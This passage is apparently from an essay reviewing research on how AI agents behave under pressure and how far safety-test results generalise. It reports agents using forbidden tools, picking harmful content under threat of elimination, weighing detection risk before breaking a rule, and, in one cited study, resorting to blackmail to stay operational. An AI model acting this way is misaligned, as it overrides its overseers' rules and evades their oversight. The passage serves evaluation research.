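The curves are also cumulative, so they cannot fall. If an agent had the same 4.6% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 levels, its cumulative rate would be 5% with no pressure, then 9%, 21%, 35% and 46% at the levels in the table. GPT-4o's figures are close to these except at level 1. Its curve is therefore good evidence that the first message mattered, but weak evidence that the later, harsher messages had more effect than mild ones would have had. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rapid early rise doesn't fit a constant chance at all.

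The repetition also affects how to interpret a refusal. Sehwag and colleagues regard giving up on the job as good conduct, but an agent that gave up still received the next message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the levels. A tester can separate the effects of severity and repetition by starting fresh runs at levels 4, 8 and 12, and giving another group of agents the same number of neutral messages.

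Renaming the forbidden tool had a surprisingly large effect. In the runs described so far, its name made it sound harmful. When Sehwag and colleagues gave it an innocuous name but kept the warnings about its consequences, the average final rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For the three models with the lowest rates, the new name alone raised the rate more than all twelve pressure messages did.

| Model | Harmful name, no pressure | Harmful name, full pressure | Innocuous name, no pressure (estimate) |
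|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 33% |

A new name doesn't block any route or add a deadline, so it counts as zero on a scale of pressure. A tester who had only increased the pressure would have ranked these models as the safest of the twelve and missed the condition in which they broke the rules most. The models probably didn't break the rule out of ignorance, since they answered "no" more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, although the question itself may have reminded them of the warning.

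The agents also tried the permitted tool less often as the pressure rose. The tool had failed every time they used it, so an agent that learned from experience would try it less, whether or not it was also becoming less inclined to follow the rules.

The type of pressure made little difference on average. Final rates ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial losses, with threats to the agent itself at 45.3%. We would expect a wider gap if the agents had cared much more about their own survival than about their employer's money. Some agents seemed to respond to the chance of getting caught. In one published run, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that the deadline was 96 hours away and the risk of detection was only 9%, then used the forbidden tool.

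### Pressure or an instruction?

An agent might treat a senior executive's demand to finish the job as an order. If it then breaks a rule, it may just be following the more recent or more forceful of two conflicting instructions, which would not show that it is willing to break rules for the sake of its goal. Some PropensityBench results fit this reading, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message.

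Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tried to study pressure that comes from the task rather than from what anyone says. They use "agentic pressure" for the tension that builds when an agent discovers mid-task that it can't succeed within the rules. In a pilot study, agents planned trips over more than fifty steps, or with tools that sometimes returned errors or incomplete results. The agents kept fewer of the constraints in both cases, although nobody had urged them to hurry. Long tasks and faulty tools also make accidental violations more likely, so the pilot can't show that the agents broke constraints in order to succeed.

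In their main experiment, Jiang and Tang added strict rules to tasks in travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and to a medical scenario, and wrote requests that conflicted with those rules. In one task, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but a rule forbade flying. Some tasks were impossible within the rules, and the right response to these was to refuse and explain why.

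| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Task success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to succeed, but the table supports that only for GPT-4o and, weakly, for Llama-3-70B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell most, but its success also fell. The success measure also counts both tasks completed by breaking the rules and well-explained refusals of impossible tasks. Even under low pressure, the best model failed more than a quarter of the checks, so a good part of the rule-breaking must be ordinary error.

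In the Tokyo case, the agent looked for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried several alternatives, and only then decided to book a flight as an exception. When Jiang and Tang removed the signs of urgency but still left no workable permitted route, the agent apologised and said that no such route existed. The violation here depended on urgency as well as the lack of a permitted route, so a test without the deadline would have recorded only a refusal.

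Urgent wording doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. In another version, Jiang and Tang kept both the urgency and the repeated failures from reaching the part of the agent that made the plans. Rule-following still fell by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 22.4 in the original version, and by 14.6 for GPT-4o, compared with 16.6. Either some of the pressure still reached the planner, or the conflict between the request and the rules caused most of the decline.

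### A threat with harmless choices still available

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of the pressure more directly in *MemeEconomy*. In each round, an agent built on one of ten models read about a real event, chose a meme about it, and picked a community to post it in. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful because they contained slurs, mocked a disability or religion, made false claims about a public figure, or called for violence. In the high-pressure condition, an agent that failed to reach a karma target would have to leave the simulation.

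The permitted route stayed open throughout, since each round offered harmless memes as well. It was also the better route. If b is a meme's basic value, a harmless one posted in the right community earned 6b. A harmful one earned the same 70% of the time, but 30% of the time the moderators removed it and the agent lost 4b. Its expected value was therefore

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

In all 98 events, the best harmless meme had a higher expected value than the best harmful one. The agents did not know these figures, but their instructions said that harmful memes might be removed.

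All ten models chose harmful memes more often under the threat, by an average of 14.83 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.40 to 19.26). Estimates for single models are much less precise. GPT-5.1's rate, for example, rose by 21.74 points, with an interval from about 8 to 35.

This result differs from the simple threshold calculation because agents with a good permitted route still moved towards the forbidden one when something threatened their place in the game. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the models wrongly expected offensive content to do better, and that the threat made them act on that belief more often. A tester can't assume that an agent will behave well just because good behaviour is in its interest, since the agent may not know that it is.

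However, even without the threat, the models already chose harmful memes between 26% and 79% of the time. The "harmful" label was also broad. When the researchers sorted 380 of the choices by hand, they judged 152 to be truly harmful and 228 merely edgy. MemeEconomy is therefore good evidence that a threat can change how often models make harmful choices, but not that it can bring out conduct a mild test would have missed altogether.

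To find out which part of the pressure mattered, Sakib and colleagues gave three of the models the same 33 events under matched conditions and varied the instructions.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Add threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
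| Double the karma target | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Add a calmly worded elimination rule | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Add aggressive wording to that rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the rule that made the agent's participation depend on its karma clearly increased harmful choices, though it was calmly worded. The order to pursue karma aggressively had no detectable effect, and GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes less often after receiving it. This suggests that pressure does not work simply as a forceful instruction. The interval for the participation rule's effect barely excludes zero, but the rule also had the largest effect in an earlier version of the experiment.

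The models' tendency to favour harmful content evidently didn't depend on their own survival being at stake, which counts against the explanation that they were trying to save themselves. When the same three models advised a client, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often than they had chosen them when investing for themselves.

The threat did change what the agents wrote about their choices. GPT-5.1 mentioned some harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme without the threat, but only 43% of the time under it. Eight of the other nine models also mentioned harm less often under the threat. The models could still recognise harm. When shown 92 memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful, but agents under pressure in the market had acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes. The measure is crude, because it searches the agent's description of the situation for any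 of 30 words, such as "risky" or "offensive". Even so, a tester who relies on an agent's written reasoning for warnings may get fewer of them as the agent's conduct gets worse.

When Sakib and colleagues raised the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50%, the rate of harmful choices under full pressure did not clearly change either (40.4% to 42.6%). Lowering the chance to 20% increased harmful choices by 8 to 17 points across four models. They also report that agents chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds after a removal and 34.5% after a clean round, and conclude that punishment doesn't deter. But the agents that post the most harmful memes are also removed most often, so most of the rounds after a removal come from them. This gap would appear even if every agent responded sensibly to punishment.

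In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic put models from several developers into simulated companies, gave them access to sensitive information, and threatened either their goals or their continued operation. According to Mao, when it was the most direct way to keep pursuing their objective, the models sometimes resorted to blackmail, and in one extreme version they withheld an action that would have saved a life. How often the models did such things, and what form their conduct took, changed substantially with the threat and the strategies available to them.

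A tester who found such conduct could check whether the threat or the conflict over goals had caused it by running the invoice agent in four conditions. In the first, the company plans to replace the agent with a system that will pay the same suppliers. In the second, the company keeps the agent but decides to stop paying some of the suppliers. The third condition combines these changes, and the fourth includes neither. If the agent misbehaves only when its replacement would also pay the suppliers, it is protecting its own position. If it misbehaves only when suppliers will go unpaid, it is trying to keep the payments going.

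### Contrived scenarios and recognisable tests

Critics can reasonably object that almost no real office has a permitted tool that fails forever, a forbidden one that does the same job, and a chain of managers who send increasingly alarmed messages. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests part of this objection. It uses 904 scenarios in which behaving well has a downside for the model, such as having to admit an embarrassing mistake or abandon a goal. People with experience of AI work rated 100 of the scenarios, with five raters for each, and the average scores on a five-point scale were 3.86 for plausibility and 3.91 for naturalness. The lower plausibility ratings partly reflect deliberate attacks on the model, which were not meant to be typical.

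The 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested handled between 42.8% and 90.0% of the scenarios well. Models therefore also fail in scenarios that people find fairly believable, so strange settings alone don't explain the failures in more extreme tests. Sehwag and colleagues also had 54 reviewers check their scenarios, and removed those that the reviewers found incoherent. But a coherent scenario can still be very rare, so these ratings don't measure how often a deployed agent will meet such a situation.

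A widely used agent will meet some rare situations repeatedly. Suppose the invoice agent handles 5,000 payments a day, and one in 100,000 involves both a closed route and an urgent deadline. It will meet that combination about once every twenty days. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do with its access. An agent that can only draft payments for someone else to send may be acceptable even if it behaves badly in such cases.

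A model may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test. It might then behave unusually well because it expects somebody to read the record, or worse than it would in a real office because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Jiang and Tang suggest that their results are a conservative lower bound on the risk in real deployments. That would be right if higher stakes only added pressure, but real victims could also make an agent more careful. In MemeEconomy, the penalty for missing the target was removal from the simulation, so the agents had good reason to think that no real person would see their posts.

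A tester can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. She can build the disturbed scenario from a real day's records, changing as little as possible, so that it resembles the agent's usual work. She can also vary what she tells the agent about the people affected and see whether its behavior changes. A third method is to compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This is easy but less reliable, because whatever made the agent suspicious may also have affected its behavior directly.

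### Goals that come from the prompt

In these experiments, the agent's goal came from its instructions, which told it to finish the audit, earn karma or get the traveller to Tokyo. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection to Soares's definition of wanting. He argued that if a system wants an outcome only in the sense that it works around obstacles once a prompt has asked for that outcome, a new prompt would be enough to redirect it. He contrasted this with the usual case for AI being dangerous, which assumes that people can neither redirect a system nor test it. Another participant replied that a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe but would still want things.

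Given Christiano's objection, the experiments are evidence only about whether an agent will break a rule to achieve an assigned goal. None of them shows that the agent had a goal of its own that persisted when the prompt changed. A tester could look for one by cancelling the task partway through. If the invoice agent has started looking for a way around the approval rule and stops as soon as the manager says the payment is no longer needed, its goal came from the prompt. If it carries on, Christiano's reassurance doesn't apply to it.

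Control through the prompt is also harder than it sounds. Jiang and Tang tried stating the rules more prominently and repeating them, but GPT-4o's rule-following still fell from 68.3% to 51.1% under pressure, which was no better than without the reminders. Having it check its own plan for violations first did not help either. Removing the elimination rule in MemeEconomy did reduce harmful choices, so the right prompt change can work, but the developer has to know which change to make. Much of what an agent reads during a long task also comes from customers, colleagues and broken tools rather than from the developer.

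Another critic of Soares pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans for winning but does nothing to stop somebody from flipping over the board, because it doesn't represent the room where the game is taking place. An unusual disturbance can reveal that an agent's pursuit of a goal is either narrower or more dangerous than it seemed.

### Failing without pursuing anything

An agent may simply become confused when conditions are far from its usual ones. If it breaks a rule because it has lost track of the task, that is still a problem, but it is not pursuing a harmful goal and won't keep looking for new ways to reach one.

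Some of the rule-breaking in these studies does look like confusion. Jiang and Tang had another model score how elaborately each agent justified its violations, on a scale from 0 to 5. Qwen3-8B scored only 1.6, and they attribute its failures mainly to forgetting the rules in long tasks. In MemeEconomy, the small model Gemma3-12B chose more harmful memes than any other model, but it also often misread the events. In one round, it described something unrelated to the news article it was given.

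In PropensityBench, an agent could fairly easily call the forbidden tool by accident. It had to gather several pieces of information before it could use the permitted tool, whereas the forbidden tool needed none, and a single call to it ended the run. A small chance of a careless call at each level would add up across levels, as the calculation for GPT-4o showed. But carelessness alone would spread those calls throughout each level, and GPT-4o made nearly all of them right after a pressure message.

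The stronger models' behavior is harder to explain as confusion. GPT-4o completed more tasks while breaking more rules, which an agent failing at random would be unlikely to do. It also scored 4.6 for its justifications, but these are weaker evidence than its success rate, because language models can produce fluent reasons for actions that had other causes, and GPT-4o itself judged the justifications.

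The tester can tell the difference more reliably by repeating the same severe scenario. Suppose she runs the invoice agent ten times with every permitted route closed, and it breaks a rule in six runs. If it uses the password in all six to pay the right supplier the right amount, the failures have a common target, and she should expect the agent to find other routes when the company removes the password. If it uses the password in one run, pays the wrong supplier in two, deletes an invoice in two and emails a customer by mistake in one, the failure rate is the same, but the failures have no common target. Better instructions or a shorter task might fix that agent, although it shouldn't have the password in the meantime.

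## How far results carry beyond the tested range

Suppose the invoice agent has finished 300 runs without using the administrator's password. The company now wants to have it process a million real payments, and some of these will involve conditions the tester never tried.

Her clean record does put a limit on how often the agent misbehaves. If a bad outcome has probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs she can set a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons judging an operation that has had no complications in published reports or in their own practice. After 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, which would still allow 10,000 bad outcomes in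 a million payments.

The limit applies only to the mix of conditions that the runs came from. Suppose one payment in 1,000 involves a severe disturbance, and the agent always uses the password in those cases and never in others. If the tester draws her 300 runs from ordinary use, the chance that they include no severe case is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. She will probably see a perfect record, even though the company will have about 1,000 bad outcomes in a million payments. The rule still holds, because the true rate of 0.1% is below her limit of 1%. But she would be wrong to treat the record as evidence about severe cases, because it contains none.

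The rule gives no protection if her test environment leaves out severe disturbances. A million clean runs there would give a limit of 3 in a million, but the company would still see one bad outcome in every 1,000 payments.

Drawing more ordinary runs is an inefficient way to find the problem. A tester would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including a severe case, but one deliberately severe run would reveal the behaviour. If the agent misbehaved in only a tenth of severe cases, the tester would need about 30,000 ordinary runs or 29 severe ones for the same chance of seeing it.

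Deliberate tests measure the rate of bad outcomes within severe conditions, so the evaluator has to multiply that rate by how often those conditions occur. If 300 severe runs are all clean, the upper limit on the rate for severe cases is 1%. Severe cases make up one payment in 1,000, so under that limit they add at most one bad outcome per 100,000 payments. Ordinary sampling would take 300,000 clean runs to support the same overall limit. But the figure of one in 1,000 has to come from the company's records, and if outages become ten times as common next year, the overall limit also rises tenfold.

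### Estimating rare failures

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Sampling from a fixed set of conditions shows how common a failure is, unless the failure is too rare to appear in the sample. Searching for inputs that cause failures finds them quickly but doesn't show how often they would occur.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model writes an absurdly long answer. She tries 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest answers. She then makes small changes to those ten until she has 100 prompts again, accepting only prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the ten. She again keeps the ten with the longest answers and repeats the process. If 20 of the next 100 answers exceed the limit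 she cares about, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500. The method produced estimates for ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

The result is still a probability for one source of prompts. The researchers drew theirs from random points in a second model's vocabulary space, and their estimates changed substantially when they changed that model. They say their figures do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use. The method also needs a scale of near misses. Answer length is one such scale, but a tester worried about the password would have to devise her own, perhaps by scoring whether the agent opened the shared folder or searched for other ways to pay. If the agent shows no sign of trouble until it breaks the rule, the method's early stages have no near misses to build on.

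*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies a different kind of rarity, where the prompt stays fixed and the model occasionally gives a harmful answer by chance. The method samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, which often produces harmful ones, and weights each answer by how much less likely the real model is to give it. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. A tester can use it to estimate how much luck contributed to a clean run, but only for the situation she chose.

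Another approach is to make the test conditions closely resemble real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply and has a new model write a replacement. It counts the failures before release to forecast their rates, then checks the forecasts against real traffic afterwards. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92% of the time for categories of behaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures, or may bring them out at different rates.

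### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A tester can sometimes forecast failures that never occurred in her test. A prompt that draws a safe answer once may draw a harmful one on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the prompt produces a given behaviour, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

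Suppose that in the worst of 100 situations the invoice agent uses the password with probability 10⁻⁵, and in the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. A test of those 1,000 situations would probably not show the agent using the password at all. But the exponent has gone from −5 to −3, a factor of 0.6, with a tenfold increase in situations. If that trend continues, the exponent will be −1.8 for the worst of 10,000 situations and −1.08 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1.6% and 8.3%.

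Jones and colleagues fit this trend by converting each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If a share 1/n of prompts score above Q(n), they assume that for large n

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

One method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it beyond the tested range. Statistical theory gives some reason to expect a straight line at the extreme end of many distributions, but not all.

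The first test of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

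They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They focused on tests in which no instructions had made the harmful answer the more likely one. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer in the larger set were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Their forecasts of how often instructions would make the harmful answer the more likely one were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. A factor of 11 is a large error, but a developer could still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect one failure a year or several a day. Choosing an answer to a question is much easier to measure than acting over a long task, so the accuracy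 may not carry over to agents.

These forecasts all assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests.

The method would also fail on the agent that always uses the password in severe cases and never in others. Its elicitation probability is 100% in the one case in 1,000 that is severe and exactly zero in the rest, so ordinary cases show no rising trend to extend. Forecasting works when dangerous situations are more extreme versions of those tested. The test data contain no sign of a sudden change of behaviour outside the tested range, like that of the system with a strong pull and a narrow basin.

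### Two inner models behind the same behaviour

Perhaps the tester can do better by working out what the agent believes and then predicting what it would do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far this can go. They assume that an agent chooses the action it expects to work best according to an inner model of the world. They call the agent *grounded* in an environment if its inner model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there:

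P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables in the situation, P_d for their true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the agent's model.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A patient's outcome also depends on blood pressure and on hidden traits such as fitness, which divide patients into five equally common types. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets every patient's blood pressure to the improved level.

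The table shows two inner models that both fit all the observations. Each pair of entries gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Outcome without the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improved level | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | Other level | bad, good | bad, bad | good, bad |
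| 3 | Other level | good, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| 4 | Improved level | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | Other level | bad, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| Share with a good outcome | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

An AI with model A chooses treatment 1 with or without the drug, but one with model B switches from treatment 1 to treatment 0 with the drug. No amount of data from patients without the drug would show which model the AI has.

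The two models' predictions are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at the improved level, so the drug changes nothing for them. The predictions differ for the other three types because nobody has seen how those patients respond at that level. Prediction is therefore easier when the new condition was already common.

Theorem 1 turns this into an exact test. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one decision. Suppose an intervention sets a variable to the value z, and outcomes Y are scored from 0 to 1. If the observer has no other information about the case, she can rule out decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

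E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) > E_d\*[Y | z] · P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

E_d[Y | z] is the average outcome of decision d in observed cases that already had the value z, and P_d(z) is the share of such cases. The left side is the worst the agent could expect from d, assuming an outcome of 0 in every case that did not have the value z. The right side is the best it could expect from d\*, assuming an outcome of 1 in all such cases. The observer can rule out d\* only if the worst case for d is better than the best case for d\*. The full theorem also covers an observer who knows other facts about the case, such as the patient's age.

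In the medical example, treatment 1 ranges from 0.4 in the worst case to 1 in the best, and treatment 0 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 (0.2 + 0.6). These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The inequality shows how common the new condition has to be. Suppose a share q of observed cases already had it, whichever decision the agent made. Then d must beat d\* in those cases by more than (1 − q)/q, which is about 1 percentage point at q = 0.99, 11 points at q = 0.9 and 67 points at q = 0.6. If q is 0.5 or less, no gap is large enough. In the medical example q is 0.4, so observers could not have predicted the AI's choice however much better one treatment had been.

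For the invoice agent, the new condition might be that every permitted payment route is closed. If this happened in 2% of the recorded cases, the record alone can't prove that the agent will avoid any particular action when someone closes all the routes. Many of the inner models that fit the record would be bizarre, though, and a tester may have good reasons to think some of them unlikely. She can also close the routes and observe what the agent does.

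Bellot and colleagues also considered observers with more or less information. Seeing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range of possible inner models. Theorem 3 shows that an observer can never rule out any decision if the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but nobody has specified how.

The results depend on several assumptions. The agent must behave as if it had a causal model without loops, be grounded, and choose what it expects to be best. The observer must know the effects of every decision, including ones the agent rarely makes, and be able to see the outcome the agent is trying to improve. Relaxing these assumptions makes prediction harder. In the medical example, the worst-case advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, but it falls to −0.55 if the agent's beliefs may differ slightly from reality.

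The assumption about the agent's target is the most troubling one for a safety test. If the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage is −0.64. If nobody knows how the AI's notion relates to the measured outcome, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value, which gives no information. The CoinRun agents, which ran to the right when they were supposed to collect the coin, show that an agent's target can differ from the intended one in practice.

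### What wide competence implies

The medical AI is hard to predict partly because it has worked under only one set of conditions. When an agent performs well under many sets of conditions, fewer beliefs are consistent with its behavior.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, measured performance by *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. They considered an agent that keeps its regret below δ when someone sets or alters any variable in its environment, or does several such things at random with known probabilities. They proved that in almost all environments such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model. For each variable v with direct causes pa, the recovered probabilities P′ satisfy

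|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the medical example, suppose the hospital gives a random share s of patients the drug that sets blood pressure to the improved level, and gives everyone else a drug that sets it to the other level. The AI knows s but not which patient got which drug. Under model A, treatment 1 does better by 60 points with the first drug and worse by 20 points with the second, so an AI with that model should switch from treatment 0 to treatment 1 when s passes 25%. Under model B, treatment 1 is never better, so an AI with that model has no reason to switch. If the real world works like model A, an AI that chooses well at every value of s can't have model B.

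Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent knows what has changed and that its decisions don't affect the environment. The second assumption would exclude most agents, including one that sends payments, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a similar result without it. Richens and Everitt expect that one could still recover some causal knowledge from agents that cope with only a smaller set of changes, but that the model would be less complete. Even an agent that copes with the full set of changes may have missed weak causes if it has some regret.

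A second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe a goal by its depth n, the number of steps the agent must achieve in order. They assume that for every goal up to that depth, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Then

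|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To recover the estimate, the observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the invoice agent will retry a payment 20 times, and its first move commits it to either "at most k retries will succeed" or "more than k retries will succeed". If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches 7, it is acting as if a retry works roughly 35% of the time.

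The table gives the largest possible error for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| Depth of goals | Error when P is 50% | Error when P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 51 | 10.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 501 | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |

An agent that can carry out long plans must have an accurate picture of common events. But if an event has a probability of 1%, the agent's estimate can be off by twice that probability at a plan depth of 51, so the agent could perform at that level while treating the event as impossible. Severe disturbances are often rare, so competence over long tasks is weak evidence that an agent understands what happens in a rare emergency.

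Short-horizon agents don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, its choices don't reveal how likely an action is to work, even if it always picks the one most likely to work. An invoice agent that handles each message separately could do well for years without a world model.

The requirement of competence at every goal is strict, and real agents fail some goals completely. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a small average error as long as average performance on long goals was good. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) then proved a version of the result that requires only good average performance and allows the agent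 to choose at random. Nayebi also stresses that the tasks determine which knowledge an agent needs. If no task depends on telling two situations apart, good performance doesn't show that the agent can tell them apart.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. The agents may also choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. Above that level, an agent could meet the standard without revealing anything by tossing a coin between the two goals every time. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't choose at random.

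A tester still needs to test a wide range of disturbances, because these theorems all assume an agent that already performs well across a wide range. If she has tested the invoice agent only on short outages, she doesn't know whether the theorems apply to it. The theorems also cover only what the agent knows, not what it will do with that knowledge. Richens and Everitt showed that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other objective in the same environment. So an agent that understands payments well enough to get them through every kind of outage probably also understands them well enough to divert them.

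### What may be extrapolated

A tester can fairly safely predict how an agent will do under a new mix of conditions that she has already tested separately. Suppose the invoice agent mishandles 0.1% of payments in ordinary conditions, 1% during hour-long outages and 60% when every permitted route is closed. It will mishandle about 0.19% of all payments at an office where these conditions make up 97%, 2.9% and 0.1% of payments, and about 0.74% at an office where they make up 95%, 4% and 1%. She can calculate this without new runs, as long as the agent's version hasn't changed and each condition means the same thing in both offices.

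Results are less reliable for magnitudes between two tested ones, because an agent can handle a short delay and a long one but still pay twice after a medium one. Beyond the largest tested magnitude, a smooth curve of failure rates supports a guess about the next level, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate. Results for outages don't cover a new kind of disturbance, such as the renamed tool in PropensityBench, and separate tests of outages and misspelled names don't show how the agent behaves when both happen on the same day.

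A tester can learn more from a failure than from a success. If the agent uses the password once in a run that she can repeat, she knows that it can find the password and will sometimes use it, and clean runs under other conditions don't change that. She still needs more runs to learn how often this happens and which part of the situation caused it. Evidence of skill also generalizes further than evidence of restraint. An agent that has worked around many different obstacles to a permitted goal can probably work around similar obstacles to a forbidden one, but its good conduct while permitted routes were open is weak evidence of how it will behave once they close.

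An evaluator can check her extrapolations with little extra work. If she has tested outages of up to three days, she can write down the success rate she expects for a week-long outage, with a margin of error, and then run that test. If she expects 40% and measures 5%, the trend within her tested range predicts poorly outside it, and she should not use it to predict the effects of a month-long outage.

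## Stating the verdict as a degree, a yes or no, or a curve

Suppose a company is choosing between two invoice agents, A and B. A tester puts both through payment service outages of different lengths and records how often each agent still gets the supplier paid. She also looks up how common outages of each length have been.

| Length of outage | Share of real outages | Agent A's success rate | Agent B's success rate |
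|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 10 minutes | 25% | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 1 hour | 10% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1 day | 4% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 3 days | 1% | 0.02 | 0.70 |

A's rate is nearly perfect up to an hour and then drops sharply, while B's is mediocre throughout but hardly falls. Which of them pursues the target more reliably depends on how the tester summarizes the five rates.

| Summary rule | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
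|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by ordinary use | 0.93 | 0.79 | A |
| Average with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| Worst case | 0.02 | 0.70 | B |
| Levels passed with a mark of 0.9 | First three | None | A |
| Levels passed with a mark of 0.5 | First three | All five | B |

A does better in ordinary use because 95% of outages last an hour or less. B would do better if outages of a day or more grew from 5% of the total to over 23%. B would also be the better choice if long outages stayed at 5% but a failure in one did more than about five and a half times as much damage as a failure in a short outage.

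Even with equal weights, the average depends on how many levels the tester puts at each end of the scale. If she added five levels shorter than a minute, and both agents did as well there as at one minute, the averages would be 0.792 for A and 0.775 for B, putting A ahead. The worst-case score depends on where the range stops, since both agents might score zero in a month-long outage.

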